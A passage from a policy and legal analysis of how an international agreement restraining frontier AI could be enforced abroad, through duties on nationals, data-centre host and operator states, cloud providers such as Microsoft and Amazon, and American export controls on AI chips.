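### Making states police their nationals abroad

If a restrained state bans frontier research only on its own soil, anyone who objects can continue it abroad. That is the main argument for requiring states to police their citizens everywhere. The Chemical Weapons Convention already requires its members to apply their criminal law to their own nationals who do prohibited work anywhere in the world. A government also has some influence over citizens abroad, because most of them want to renew their passports, visit their parents and perhaps retire at home.

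MIRI's draft is less explicit. Scher and colleagues intend its rule against assisting banned research to cover cases such as a company in one country hiring someone in a second to operate chips in a third. All three states would then have to act. They do not say what happens when the employee is a citizen of a fourth country. MIRI answers this in its LessWrong post, where it argues that the duty not to assist should apply to people wherever they go, and that researchers who move to a state outside the agreement should know that they risk arrest.

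Khan's case shows a problem with this proposal, because Pakistan, which had authority over him as its national, wanted him to do what he did. A duty based on nationality works only if the home state is a willing member, and the researchers most likely to be recruited come from states that are not. The agreement would therefore also have to bind the state where a person learned the work, which in Khan's case was the Netherlands. That state could require researchers of any nationality to accept lasting limits on frontier work as a condition of joining a laboratory, but it would have trouble enforcing those limits once the researchers had gone home.

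The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights guarantees everyone the freedom to leave any country, including their own. States may restrict this freedom by law where necessary for national security or a few other purposes. The committee that monitors the covenant has said that holding state secrets is not enough by itself to justify stopping someone from leaving. In 2006 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia for refusing a passport to a former employee of a state rocket company, years after he had resigned. The court pointed out that he could have passed on what he knew without travelling. This applies even more to AI researchers, who can explain a training method over a video call.

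Britain and the United States are parties to the covenant, while China has signed but not ratified it. A general exit ban on AI researchers would probably be unlawful in Britain. A supporter of the agreement can reply that it can prohibit the work without restricting travel. This is the better approach, and the American rule of 2022 works this way. But the government then has to find out what its citizens are doing abroad, and can usually punish them only if they return. China's new regulation has the same weakness. Citizens who endanger national security abroad face an exit ban of six months to three years that starts when they return, so anyone who expects one has a reason to stay away.

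If a researcher had British and Canadian passports, and Britain were restrained while Canada was permitted, Britain could forbid the researcher to do frontier work in Toronto, but Canada would have no reason to help enforce this against its own citizen. The researcher could also escape the ban by giving up the British passport. Something like this has already happened under the American rule. Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese equipment maker AMEC, was an American citizen when the rule took effect, and the company's 2024 annual report listed him as Chinese. China does not recognise dual nationality, and its citizens who settle abroad and take another nationality automatically lose their Chinese one, so a restrained China would lose its authority over them just when that authority became useful.

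The parties could go by each person's nationality on a fixed date, as they could for companies. But prosecuting a former citizen for work done lawfully in another country would stretch a state's jurisdiction a long way. The rule would also harm the permitted state. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in KrASIA, estimates that Chinese researchers do between a quarter and a third of American AI research. If China were restrained and the United States were not, a duty on Chinese nationals would require many people in American laboratories to stop work, and Washington would probably respond by offering them citizenship.

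A treaty can list a chip by its speed, but listing the ideas that a person may not use is much harder. MIRI's draft bans improvements in training that would "significantly increase" the capabilities of general-purpose models, and permits research on applications such as medical diagnosis. The same person can do both kinds of research with much the same skills. American nuclear law faced a similar problem after 1946, when it made certain information about weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thought of it. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether the law was constitutional.

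Scher and colleagues propose that an international body keep the definitions up to date and answer researchers' questions about particular projects. Their draft also provides for interviewing people who used to do restricted research and monitoring where they work. This shifts attention from what researchers know to the jobs they take, which inspectors can check. If a former frontier researcher joins a hospital software company in State E, for example, inspectors can ask how many chips the company has and what it is training.

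Monitoring on this scale is feasible for several hundred people, and perhaps for 5,000, but not for the roughly 70,000 who attend the main AI conferences, most of whom have never worked on a large training run. A short list would miss some capable people, especially young ones, and the parties would have to keep it secret from the states they were most worried about.

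## Data centres abroad: host state, operator's state and chip maker's state

Data centres are easier to monitor than researchers. A one-gigawatt data centre uses as much electricity as about 700,000 homes, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). But three states can claim authority over the same data centre: the state where it stands, the home state of the company that runs it, and the state whose technology is in the chips.

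The host state can inspect the building, cut off its power or seize the machines. The operator's state can order its company to refuse a customer, which the company can usually do remotely by closing an account. The chip maker's state can block further supplies of chips or attach conditions to them. This works slowly because installed chips keep running. Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips contained no remote off switch, so a government relying on this power alone might have to wait several years for the chips to become outdated.

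### How much of the world's compute American companies run

Richardson and colleagues tried to measure the operator's claim. In mid-2024 they searched 193 countries for data centre projects outside the United States and found 775, in 123 countries, with a combined value of $360 billion. These included projects that had not yet been built. For each country, they asked the AI search tool Perplexity the same question about "sovereign compute projects". They then checked the news articles, government announcements and industry reports it found by hand, and searched Google and industry databases where it found nothing clear.

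A company counted as an operator if it ran the data centre or sold cloud services from it, but not if it only supplied money or hardware.

| Operator | Projects | Value | AI projects | AI value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese, including inside China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Chinese, outside China only | 6% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Domestic | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
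| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than a fifth of the projects but almost half by value, because they tend to run the big ones. The paper also states that foreign companies operated about 53 percent of the projects by value, but that seems to count Chinese companies inside China as foreign. Without them, the figure is about 49 percent.

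The data have several weaknesses. Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for more than half the projects. They used investment as a stand-in for compute, although a given sum buys more chips where construction is cheap or the buyer gets a bulk discount. Information about projects in China was scarce. The search ended before the largest Gulf projects were announced, so the shares may be different now.

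The paper combines its results with an estimate that 54 percent of the world's compute capacity is in the United States. Adding 48 percent of the remaining 46 percent gives American authorities a possible claim to about 76 percent of the total. The total would be nearly 90 percent if American companies also ran three-quarters of the value with no known operator, as they did where the operator was known. The World Bank estimates that the United States has 87 percent of cloud computing exports, but that is a different quantity because it includes servers in Virginia rented to foreigners.

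An American promise to forgo frontier AI only on American soil would leave out a large amount of compute that American companies run abroad. Richardson and colleagues expect that Washington would have to negotiate any claim to that compute with the host states. American but not Chinese operators had recorded investments in 26 countries, Chinese but not American operators in eight, and both in five.

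### Territory, provider and chip

Many governments want "compute sovereignty" and try to get it by attracting data centres. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in their paper on AI compute sovereignty, divide the idea into three levels: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that sell the chips. A data centre in France that is owned by the French company OVHcloud and runs on Nvidia chips is French at the first two levels and American at the third.

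A study examined nine cloud providers with about 70 percent of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that these providers had 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of large, connected data centres. The 132 regions with AI chips were in 33 countries, only 24 of which had the infrastructure to train models. American companies ran 87 of the 132, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*.

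China's share is about 30 percent in the Oxford study and 5 percent in Richardson and colleagues' data. The Oxford study counts cloud regions regardless of size, including those inside China and the United States. It covers only public clouds, so it would miss a data centre that a company builds for its own use.

There is much less variety at the chip level. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every AI project for which they had chip data. Governments that want to depend less on the United States can buy "sovereign" packages from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* concludes that these give customers more control over infrastructure and data but often just rearrange their dependence.

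Considering only the host state, the operator's state and the chip maker's state leaves out the customer. Someone who rents chips to train a model may come from a fourth country, and that country may be the one that promised not to build frontier AI.

### OpenAI in Abu Dhabi

On 15 May 2025 Donald Trump and the president of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, the largest outside the United States. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's announcement, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirati company G42 will build the campus and American companies will help run it. The compute is for American hyperscalers (companies that run very large cloud data centres) and other cloud providers that have approval.

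G42 is hard to separate from the Emirati state. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) notes that Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for Nvidia chips and other technology. This is one of the closest existing parallels to the nonproliferation bargain, although the UAE did not give up its own AI ambitions.

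The first phase is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster. In the November 2026 update of *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, the research group Epoch AI expected the first 200 megawatts to open in December and the rest by about January 2028, though its latest detailed satellite image was a year old. Epoch AI thinks that G42 probably owns the chips and that OpenAI will use them. The first 200 megawatts would supply as much compute as 253,000 Nvidia H100s. At full speed, that much compute could repeat GPT-4's training run in less than a day and reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over an hour.

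The United States has gradually made the chips easier to get. In November 2025 it allowed the leading companies in the UAE and Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s each, or the equivalent, according to the Russian site ServerNews (2026). In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into its most favoured group of countries, partly as a reward for Emirati help in the war against Iran (BIS, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE*, 2026). *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) lists G42, Amazon and xAI among the companies that no longer need licences for chips there. But BIS must still approve each recipient by name (*US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs), so it could presumably withdraw G42's approval.

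The UAE could switch the campus off most easily, because it controls the police, the power supply and, through Sheikh Tahnoun, the company that built the site. The American government could order OpenAI to stop training there and delete its weights, but the working chips would remain in Abu Dhabi.

If the United States were a restrained state and the UAE were not, OpenAI would have to leave, and G42 could use the chips itself or look for another customer. That would break the rule about approved users, and Washington could respond by stopping further deliveries. This threat is strong while the campus is growing and needs new chips every year, but it would be much weaker if the UAE decided it had enough chips.

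If the UAE were restrained instead, it would have to close the campus or convince inspectors that nobody trained frontier models there, while OpenAI could move the work to Texas. The UAE would bear most of the loss, since G42 probably owns the chips and could not easily sell them without American consent.

Iran has no legal claim to any of these data centres, but it has come closer than any other state to shutting some of them down. Its attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans for the campus. The first phase would go ahead with more protection, but the rest would probably be split into smaller sites around the country, some of them underground. G42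 said that work was progressing as planned. Dispersing the campus would make it harder to bomb but also harder for inspectors to check.

### Chinese companies in Southeast Asia

Since November 2023, American law has required a licence to export advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to another country. Wise's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* describes guidance from May 2026 confirming that the requirement still applies. Chinese companies could avoid the requirement by renting chips owned by others. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in Southeast Asian data centres leased from non-Chinese owners.

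The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives holding data to train a model. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips, and the engineers planned to take the finished model home. Such servers usually hold eight chips each. If these did, the company had about 2,400 chips, enough to reach MIRI's limit in about five days at full speed.

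In the other deal, the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for roughly $100 million, to serve the Shanghai company INF Tech. Indosat owned the chips, Indonesia hosted them, and the model developer was Chinese.

Malaysia or Indonesia could close such a data centre, and the owner could end the lease. American inspectors would need the host state's consent. When BIS agents made a check in Singapore in June 2025, during an investigation of the cloud company Megaspeed, local law-enforcement officials accompanied them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). But the US government can put pressure on owners who want more chips, and under a rule in force since 19 November, owners who already supply large amounts of compute to Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence.

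China has the least power over the chips. Beijing can order a Chinese company to stop training, but the servers' owner can then rent them to somebody else.

### Which state would be in breach

The table shows which state would break each promise if OpenAI trained a frontier model in Abu Dhabi, or if a Chinese company trained one in a rented Malaysian data centre. It assumes that every state involved has made the promise.

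| Promise | OpenAI in Abu Dhabi | Chinese company in Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | The UAE, even if OpenAI only ran finished models there | Malaysia, if the data centre is large enough |
| Owning | The United States, and perhaps the UAE because of G42 | China, and perhaps the home state of the data centre's owner |
| Building, if it covers a state's companies | The United States | China |
| Building, if it covers a state's territory | The UAE | Malaysia |

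Whether owning a data centre counts as a breach depends on the meaning of "frontier work". If the term includes renting out chips for a frontier training run, G42 does frontier work and the UAE is in breach. If it covers only developing models, renting out the chips is not a breach. A treaty should define the term, because the company renting out the chips is often the easiest party to find and may be the only one that can stop the run immediately.

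The United States supplied the chips in both cases, but it would break none of these promises in Malaysia. It might break a separate duty not to assist prohibited training, such as the one in MIRI's draft. A supplier could reasonably object to being held responsible for a lease it did not know about and had tried to prevent, so the duty would probably have to depend on what the supplier knew or should have checked.

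Malaysia would also have trouble finding out. Based on the figures for H100s, 2,400 chips draw less than 2 megawatts before cooling, too little to stand out in a country with many large data centres. The training data arrived by plane rather than over the internet. The Chinese company reportedly rented the servers through a firm registered in Malaysia with Malaysian directors, so an inspector who read the lease would have taken the customer for a local business unless they traced its ultimate parent.

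## Cloud providers and the AI companies that depend on them

The Chinese company in Malaysia only needed to rent chips. Many AI developers depend on a cloud provider for more than that, including investment and customers. If a French developer trains on an American company's chips, sells its models through that company's platform and has it as a shareholder, the American government may have more power over the developer than the French government does.

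A cloud provider can influence an AI company by owning shares in it, supplying its compute, holding rights to distribute its models, or being able to suspend its service. The provider's home state can use this influence by giving the provider orders, which is why Richardson and colleagues call providers "jurisdictional hooks."

| Lever | What the provider can do | Where its power ends |
|---|---|---|
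| Shares | Vote, appoint directors or block a sale | Many of these shares carry no votes |
| Compute | Decide how many chips the developer gets, and when | The developer may be able to buy elsewhere |
| Distribution rights | Sell the models, and sometimes use the technology behind them | The developer still decides which models to build |
| Suspension | Stop a training run or cut off customers within hours | It cannot make anyone do different research |

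### Microsoft and OpenAI

The best-documented relationship is between Microsoft and OpenAI. Regulators have read the companies' internal documents, so it is a good case for measuring the influence a cloud provider has over an AI developer. But both companies are American, so it does not show a state using a provider to influence a foreign developer.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, opened an inquiry in December 2023 into whether Microsoft had come to control OpenAI. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) distinguishes three levels of control. A company with "material influence" can sway another company's policy, one with "de facto control" can determine that policy, and one with a controlling interest has full legal control. The CMA acknowledges that there is no clear boundary between the first two.

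Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI and was its largest investor. But it had no right to appoint a director, and its voting rights covered little beyond the usual investor protections. OpenAI decided which models to develop.

Supplying compute gave Microsoft more power over OpenAI than owning shares did. For years Microsoft was OpenAI's only compute supplier, and the CMA found that this let Microsoft put significant pressure on OpenAI. OpenAI at first told the CMA that Microsoft had no material influence over it. In September 2024 OpenAI changed its account and described Microsoft's position with respect to five critical inputs, but the CMA removed the details from the published decision for commercial reasons.

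The inquiry also looked at the dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. OpenAI's board gave Microsoft less than an hour's notice. Two days later Microsoft hired Altman to lead a new laboratory, then offered a job to any OpenAI employee who wanted one. Most of the staff threatened to accept unless the board reinstated Altman, which it agreed to do on 21 November. The CMA concluded that Microsoft influenced these events but did not drive them, because OpenAI's executives and staff also put pressure on the board.

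In March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had a "high level of material influence" over OpenAI but not de facto control. Microsoft accepted that it had had material influence since 2019, which was too long ago for the CMA to review. The CMA could act only if Microsoft's control had increased since then, and it closed the case because it found no such increase. One reason it found no de facto control was that Microsoft had loosened its exclusive supply deal that January, which allowed OpenAI to build data centres with Oracle, SoftBank and the Emirati fund MGX.

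The CMA asked who sets OpenAI's commercial policy. The parties to an AI agreement would also want to know who can stop a training run, and a supplier can do that without de facto control of the AI company.

The relationship has loosened further since the decision. When OpenAI became a more conventional company in October 2025, it put Microsoft's stake at roughly 27 percent, worth about $135 billion. In February 2026 Amazon committed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and Quartz (2026) cited a report that Microsoft had considered suing both companies for infringing its exclusive rights.

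The two sides agreed to new terms in April, which Microsoft (2026) summarised. OpenAI may now serve its customers through any cloud provider, though its products normally launch first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but it is no longer exclusive.

Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology may matter more to an AI agreement than its shares in the company. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said during the Altman crisis that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the rights, people, compute and data to continue the work itself. If OpenAI were British and Britain promised to forgo frontier AI, Britain could close the company, but Microsoft would still have the technology and could offer the staff jobs in Seattle within days.

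### Anthropic, Mistral and their suppliers

Anthropic has relied on more than one cloud provider from early on. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission, an American competition and consumer protection agency, studied its deals with Amazon and Google alongside the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership. Their report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), put Amazon's investment in Anthropic at $8 billion and Google's at $2.55 billion. Both companies reportedly held non-voting shares. Anthropic had in turn promised to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud and at least $3 billion on Google's.

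When a cloud provider invests in an AI developer, much of the money returns to the provider as payment for chips, which FTC staff call "circular spending". The arrangement also limits the provider's risk. One provider noted in an internal document that it could rent the chips to others or use them itself if its partner ran out of money. A developer that lost its chips would be much worse off, so the provider has more bargaining power in a dispute.

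Some of the agreements also restricted how developers could sell their models. At least one effectively prevented a developer from releasing a model itself before offering it on the provider's cloud.

Moving to another provider can be slow. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Azure, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still doing so 17 months later. Developers that use Amazon's or Google's own chips may also have to rewrite their software for a different kind of chip, because each company offers its chips only through its own cloud.

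The FTC staff listed risks to watch: providers might withhold compute from their partners' rivals, absorb scarce talent, lock developers in or learn their secrets. The staff did not judge whether the partnerships were legal or whether any provider controlled its partner. All three providers develop their own models, so each competes with the partner it supplies.

In late 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's TPUs and to buy $30 billion of compute from Microsoft, which promised to invest up to $5 billion in the company. It also announced $50 billion of data centres in Texas and New York, to be built for its own use. No single provider could now stop all of Anthropic's work for long. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all American, so the American government could stop most of it by giving all three the same order.

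In February 2024 Microsoft, a US company, invested about €15 million in the French developer Mistral, agreed to supply it with compute and began selling its models on Azure. The CMA also examined this deal and found that it did not qualify for a merger review. In such cases the CMA considers whether the compute, distribution and collaboration terms make the developer dependent enough for the provider to influence its commercial policy.

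Mistral has become less dependent on Microsoft since then. The Dutch company ASML became its largest shareholder in September 2025, and Mistral has been setting up its own data centre south of Paris. But the chips there come from Nvidia, and Mistral also sells through American cloud platforms. Mistral would lose customers if the United States ordered those platforms to drop it, but its researchers could continue to train on chips already in France. The United States could slow Mistral down over several years by refusing it new chips.

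### The International Criminal Court and the CLOUD Act

Cloud providers do suspend customers, sometimes on their own initiative. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president told employees that the company had disabled some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry (Smith, 2025). Microsoft had been reviewing The Guardian's allegation that the unit used Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Smith stressed that Microsoft was a company and not a government, and so could decide what to offer its customers.

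A dispute at the International Criminal Court is closer to what an AI agreement might involve, because it began with an order from the provider's home state. On 6 February 2025 Donald Trump imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, which barred American companies from providing him services. Khan lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider, according to an Associated Press report cited by Justice Info.

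Microsoft (2025) stated that it had been in touch with the court "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official", and denied that it had ever ceased or suspended its services to the court. Smith repeated this denial to journalists, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. The denial concerns the court as a whole, so it is consistent with one person having lost his account.

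It is less clear who disconnected Khan. A Microsoft spokesperson told British MPs that the court, "not Microsoft", had turned off the account. The company later apologised for an "inaccuracy" and asked Parliament to correct the evidence, according to *Microsoft Throws Spox Under the Bus in ICC Email Flap*, Ground News' summary of The Register's reporting. Microsoft therefore probably did more than the spokesperson suggested.

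Either way, an American order took effect inside an international organisation in the Netherlands without any Dutch decision. Microsoft had good reason to take American sanctions seriously, because it had earlier paid about $3 million to settle more than 1,300 apparent violations involving Cuba, Iran, Syria and Russia, as Singh reported for Reuters. Khan could replace an email account quickly, but a developer that lost 50,000 chips might need many months to replace them.

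At a Business and Trade Committee hearing in February 2026 (*Oral evidence*, 2026), the British MP Charlie Maynard asked Microsoft how safe Britain was when American companies were so deeply involved in its government and defence systems. Hugh Milward of Microsoft replied that the company's British data centres were "not on wheels", and that the United States had an interest in continuing to export its technology. However, a provider can close a customer's account even if its data centres stay in Britain. Milward also said that Azure offered about 10,000 AI services, of which only 1,800 were available from within Britain.

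The home state can order a provider to hand over information as well as to suspend service. In 2013 Microsoft refused to hand over a customer's emails because it stored them in Dublin, and the dispute reached the Supreme Court. Congress settled it in 2018 with the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act, which requires providers under American jurisdiction to disclose data they control wherever they store it. Prosecutors still need a warrant or another legal order. A provider can ask a court to cancel a demand if the customer is not American and disclosure would break the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States, which Britain has but France does not.

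If the United States made large training runs a crime, the Act would help American prosecutors obtain evidence about a run on an American company's servers in Paris. It would not authorise them to stop the run. If the developer held the only encryption keys, the provider might have little to hand over besides billing records, though these could still be useful because they show how many chips the customer rented and for how long.

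### Cloud providers as inspectors

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that governments use this information systematically. They compare cloud providers to banks and airlines, which already check customers' identities, keep records and turn some people away on a government's behalf. Cloud providers would do the same with the few customers who use enough compute to build frontier models, and would also protect model weights from theft.

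The simplest check is to multiply the number of chips by their speed, the time the customer had them and the share of full speed they probably reached. A customer that rents 2,000 H100s for 30 days and runs them at 40 percent of full speed uses about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. The provider already has most of these figures for billing. It can refine the estimate by measuring electricity use and traffic between machines, which also help to distinguish training from running a finished model.

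The customer could divide the run among five providers, spending six days with each and moving the partly trained model between them, so each provider would see only 4 × 10²³ FLOP. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to monitor how fast a customer uses compute as well as how much, and to share information with one another. Providers cannot currently tell what data a customer is training on, or what a model can do, without looking at the customer's code and data. Customers could also disguise their work, so the monitoring methods would need regular updating.

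Closing a customer's account is much easier than judging a model. Heim and colleagues rate closing accounts as highly feasible because providers already do it. In the United States, though, they found no explicit power to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a model that someone might misuse later. Their case study was President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which would have made providers report large training runs by foreign customers. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

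Under an agreement, such a system would let a restrained state see what its companies do abroad. If a British developer rented chips in Norway from an American provider, Britain would ordinarily learn nothing about the training run. Heim and colleagues suggest that American providers could report on customers in allied countries to the customers' own governments, which would then share some of the information with Washington. With such a report, Britain could order the developer to stop. Inspectors in a scheme like MIRI's could compare the provider's records with what they find at the site.

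Google would be checking itself, since it both owns the data centres and develops Gemini. Heim and colleagues recognise this problem and think that close partners such as Microsoft and OpenAI also have unusually strong incentives to make false reports together. They suggest outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme and possibly limits on such partnerships. When the provider and the developer are not partners, a provider that develops its own models would be collecting information about a competitor, and a Chinese developer would be unlikely to welcome American companies reporting on its work.

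Customers could also move to providers in countries without such rules. To discourage this, Heim and colleagues propose an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and publicly lists countries that fall short. Countries that wanted advanced chips would have to apply the standards. The proposal resembles Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, and both depend on a few countries continuing to control the supply of chips.

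### Whether the provider is the real controller

One could therefore argue that an AI company in practice belongs to whoever runs its chips. Without those chips it cannot train a model or serve a customer, and the provider can cut off access faster than any court could act. This was a fair description of OpenAI in 2022, when its only supplier was also its main investor and held an exclusive licence to its technology.

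But even then Microsoft did not decide what OpenAI's researchers worked on. When a provider suspends a customer, the training run stops, but the researchers keep their knowledge, their plans and any copies of the partly trained model they saved elsewhere, and they can resume once they find other chips. Suspension is very useful if an agreement aims to stop large training runs, but it does little to stop research. The developer's own government would have to do that.

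Large developers have also reduced the power of any single provider by using several. This protects them in a commercial dispute, but it helps much less against a government if all the providers are from the same country. A French developer that divided its work equally among Microsoft, Amazon and Google would have almost no protection against the United States government. To protect itself from Washington, it would need a European provider or its own data centre, and enough chips to last through a dispute.

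Contracts restrain providers in a similar way. A provider that cuts off a paying customer without good reason may have to pay damages, and Microsoft promised in April 2025 to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. But Microsoft might lose, and it would probably have to comply while the case continued. Providers' standard terms usually let them suspend a customer when the law requires it, so a contract protects customers more against a provider's own decisions than against orders from its home state.

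An agreement could therefore give the provider's home state only the duty to make the provider refuse prohibited training runs, wherever the chips are, and leave control of research to the states where the developer is based and its staff work. The duty would cover Mistral when it rented chips from Microsoft, but not when it trained in its own data centre. It would add little in Google's case, because Google does not rely on an outside provider to train Gemini.

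## Export controls that follow chips and customers abroad

A government can order its own cloud providers to refuse a training run, but it has less power over a foreign company that owns its data centre. The United States has tried to control such companies by claiming authority over foreign companies that Americans own and over foreign goods that contain or depend on American technology. Its allies rejected the ownership claim during the Cold War, and most American chip controls now rely on the technology claim.

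### Trailers for China and instruments for the Soviet Union

In 1964 Fruehauf-France, a French maker of lorry trailers, agreed to sell 60 of them to the French company Berliet, which planned to export them to China. The Fruehauf Corporation of Detroit owned two-thirds of Fruehauf-France. The US Treasury applied the American embargo on China to foreign companies under American control, so it ordered the parent to stop the sale. Berliet refused to cancel and threatened to claim about five million francs, nearly three times the value of the contract.

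The American directors had a majority on the board and wanted to obey Washington. The French directors went to court, and a judge appointed a temporary administrator to run the company and carry out the contract. The Paris court of appeal upheld the appointment in May 1965, relying on French company law and not ruling on how far American jurisdiction extended. It held that the majority was not acting in the company's interest, because breaking the contract could have ruined the company and put more than 600 people out of work. The US Treasury then accepted that the parent no longer controlled its subsidiary, and took no action.

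A much larger dispute began after Poland's government imposed martial law in December 1981. Ronald Reagan restricted sales of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, which was building a pipeline to Western Europe. In June 1982 he extended the restrictions to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that made equipment with American technology under licence, even for contracts they had already signed.

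Britain ordered its firms, including John Brown Engineering, to deliver, and France did the same. Dresser-France, which had a Texan parent, obeyed the French order and shipped its compressors. Washington barred it from receiving American goods and technology, and the parent cut it off from a technical database in Pittsburgh. The European Community protested that goods and technology have no nationality, and that their origin therefore gives a state no authority over whoever holds them abroad.

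Only one court ruled directly on the American claim. Sensor Nederland, a company in The Hague, had agreed to supply a French buyer, Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles, with 2,400 strings of geophones (ground-vibration detectors used to look for oil) bound for the Soviet Union. Sensor belonged to a Dutch holding company owned by Geosource, of Houston. Sensor told the buyer that the American embargo prevented delivery, and the buyer sued.

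In *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV*, decided on 17 September 1982, the president of the district court in The Hague considered three grounds on which the United States might regulate a sale between a Dutch and a French company.

- Nationality did not justify it, because Sensor was Dutch. A treaty between the two countries, in force since 1957, provides that a company belongs to the state under whose law its founders set it up, whoever owns the shares.
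- The protective principle did not justify it either, because the judge did not think that a foreign policy aim, such as putting pressure on the Soviet Union, counted as protecting the state's security or basic functions.
- The effects principle requires direct and unlawful effects inside the United States. The judge could not see how a non-American exporter could cause any by selling the Soviet Union goods that did not come from America.

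The judge ordered Sensor to deliver by 18 October or pay 10,000 guilders a day. The ruling is a limited precedent because a single judge made it in urgent proceedings, and Reagan lifted the sanctions in November, so no higher court considered the question. The case also concerned goods of non-American origin, which makes it a much better argument against rules that follow ownership than against rules that follow American products.

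If State A ordered the example company's parent to stop frontier work at its laboratory in State B, a court in B could appoint an administrator, as the Paris judges did, or disregard the order, as the Dutch judge did. But the laboratory's staff would still depend on the parent for chips, as DeepMind's researchers in London do. Dresser-France depended in much the same way on the database in Pittsburgh.

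### The foreign direct product rule

The foreign direct product rule is the main legal tool by which the United States regulates goods that foreigners make abroad. It dates from 1959, and BIS, the export-control agency, now has several versions for different goods and customers. For advanced chips, it works in four steps:

1. The item must be of a listed kind, such as a chip above a certain speed or a server that contains one.
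2. It must be the "direct product" of listed American software or technology, or come from a factory whose essential equipment is. A chip designed with American software qualifies, and so does one made on American machines.
3. It must be going to a place or customer that the rule covers. For advanced chips, BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* set this as "any location worldwide" in 2025.
4. If it meets all three conditions, American export law applies to it as though it had been made in Ohio. The seller then has to look up whether that destination, customer or use requires a licence.

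American export law can apply to a chip that never passes through the United States. If TSMC makes an Nvidia chip in Taiwan and a Taiwanese firm builds it into a server for a Malaysian data centre, American law applies to the sale because Nvidia designed the chip in the United States and American companies made some of the machines in TSMC's factory. The law continues to apply after delivery because it also covers an "in-country transfer", which includes a change in who uses the chip or for what. The Malaysian owner may therefore need a licence from Washington to let a different customer use chips it already owns.

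In 2020 BIS used a version of the rule against Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, and TSMC stopped making Huawei's chips that September. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling Huawei more than seven million drives, some of them through its Singapore subsidiary. Foreign firms mostly comply because BIS can cut them off from American software and equipment, which chip factories cannot easily replace.

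The European Community rejected this claim in 1982, but Washington has since made it easier for allies to accept. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended the approach to more chipmaking machines but exempted about thirty countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, both of which had adopted their own controls on such machines.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, just before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to regulate where companies could put AI chips. The AI Diffusion Rule divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 allies could buy chips freely, while China and other countries under an American arms embargo could buy almost none. All other countries, including India, Switzerland, Poland and Malaysia, could import a limited amount, about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips per country by 2027. A government that signed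 an agreement with Washington on security could double its limit.

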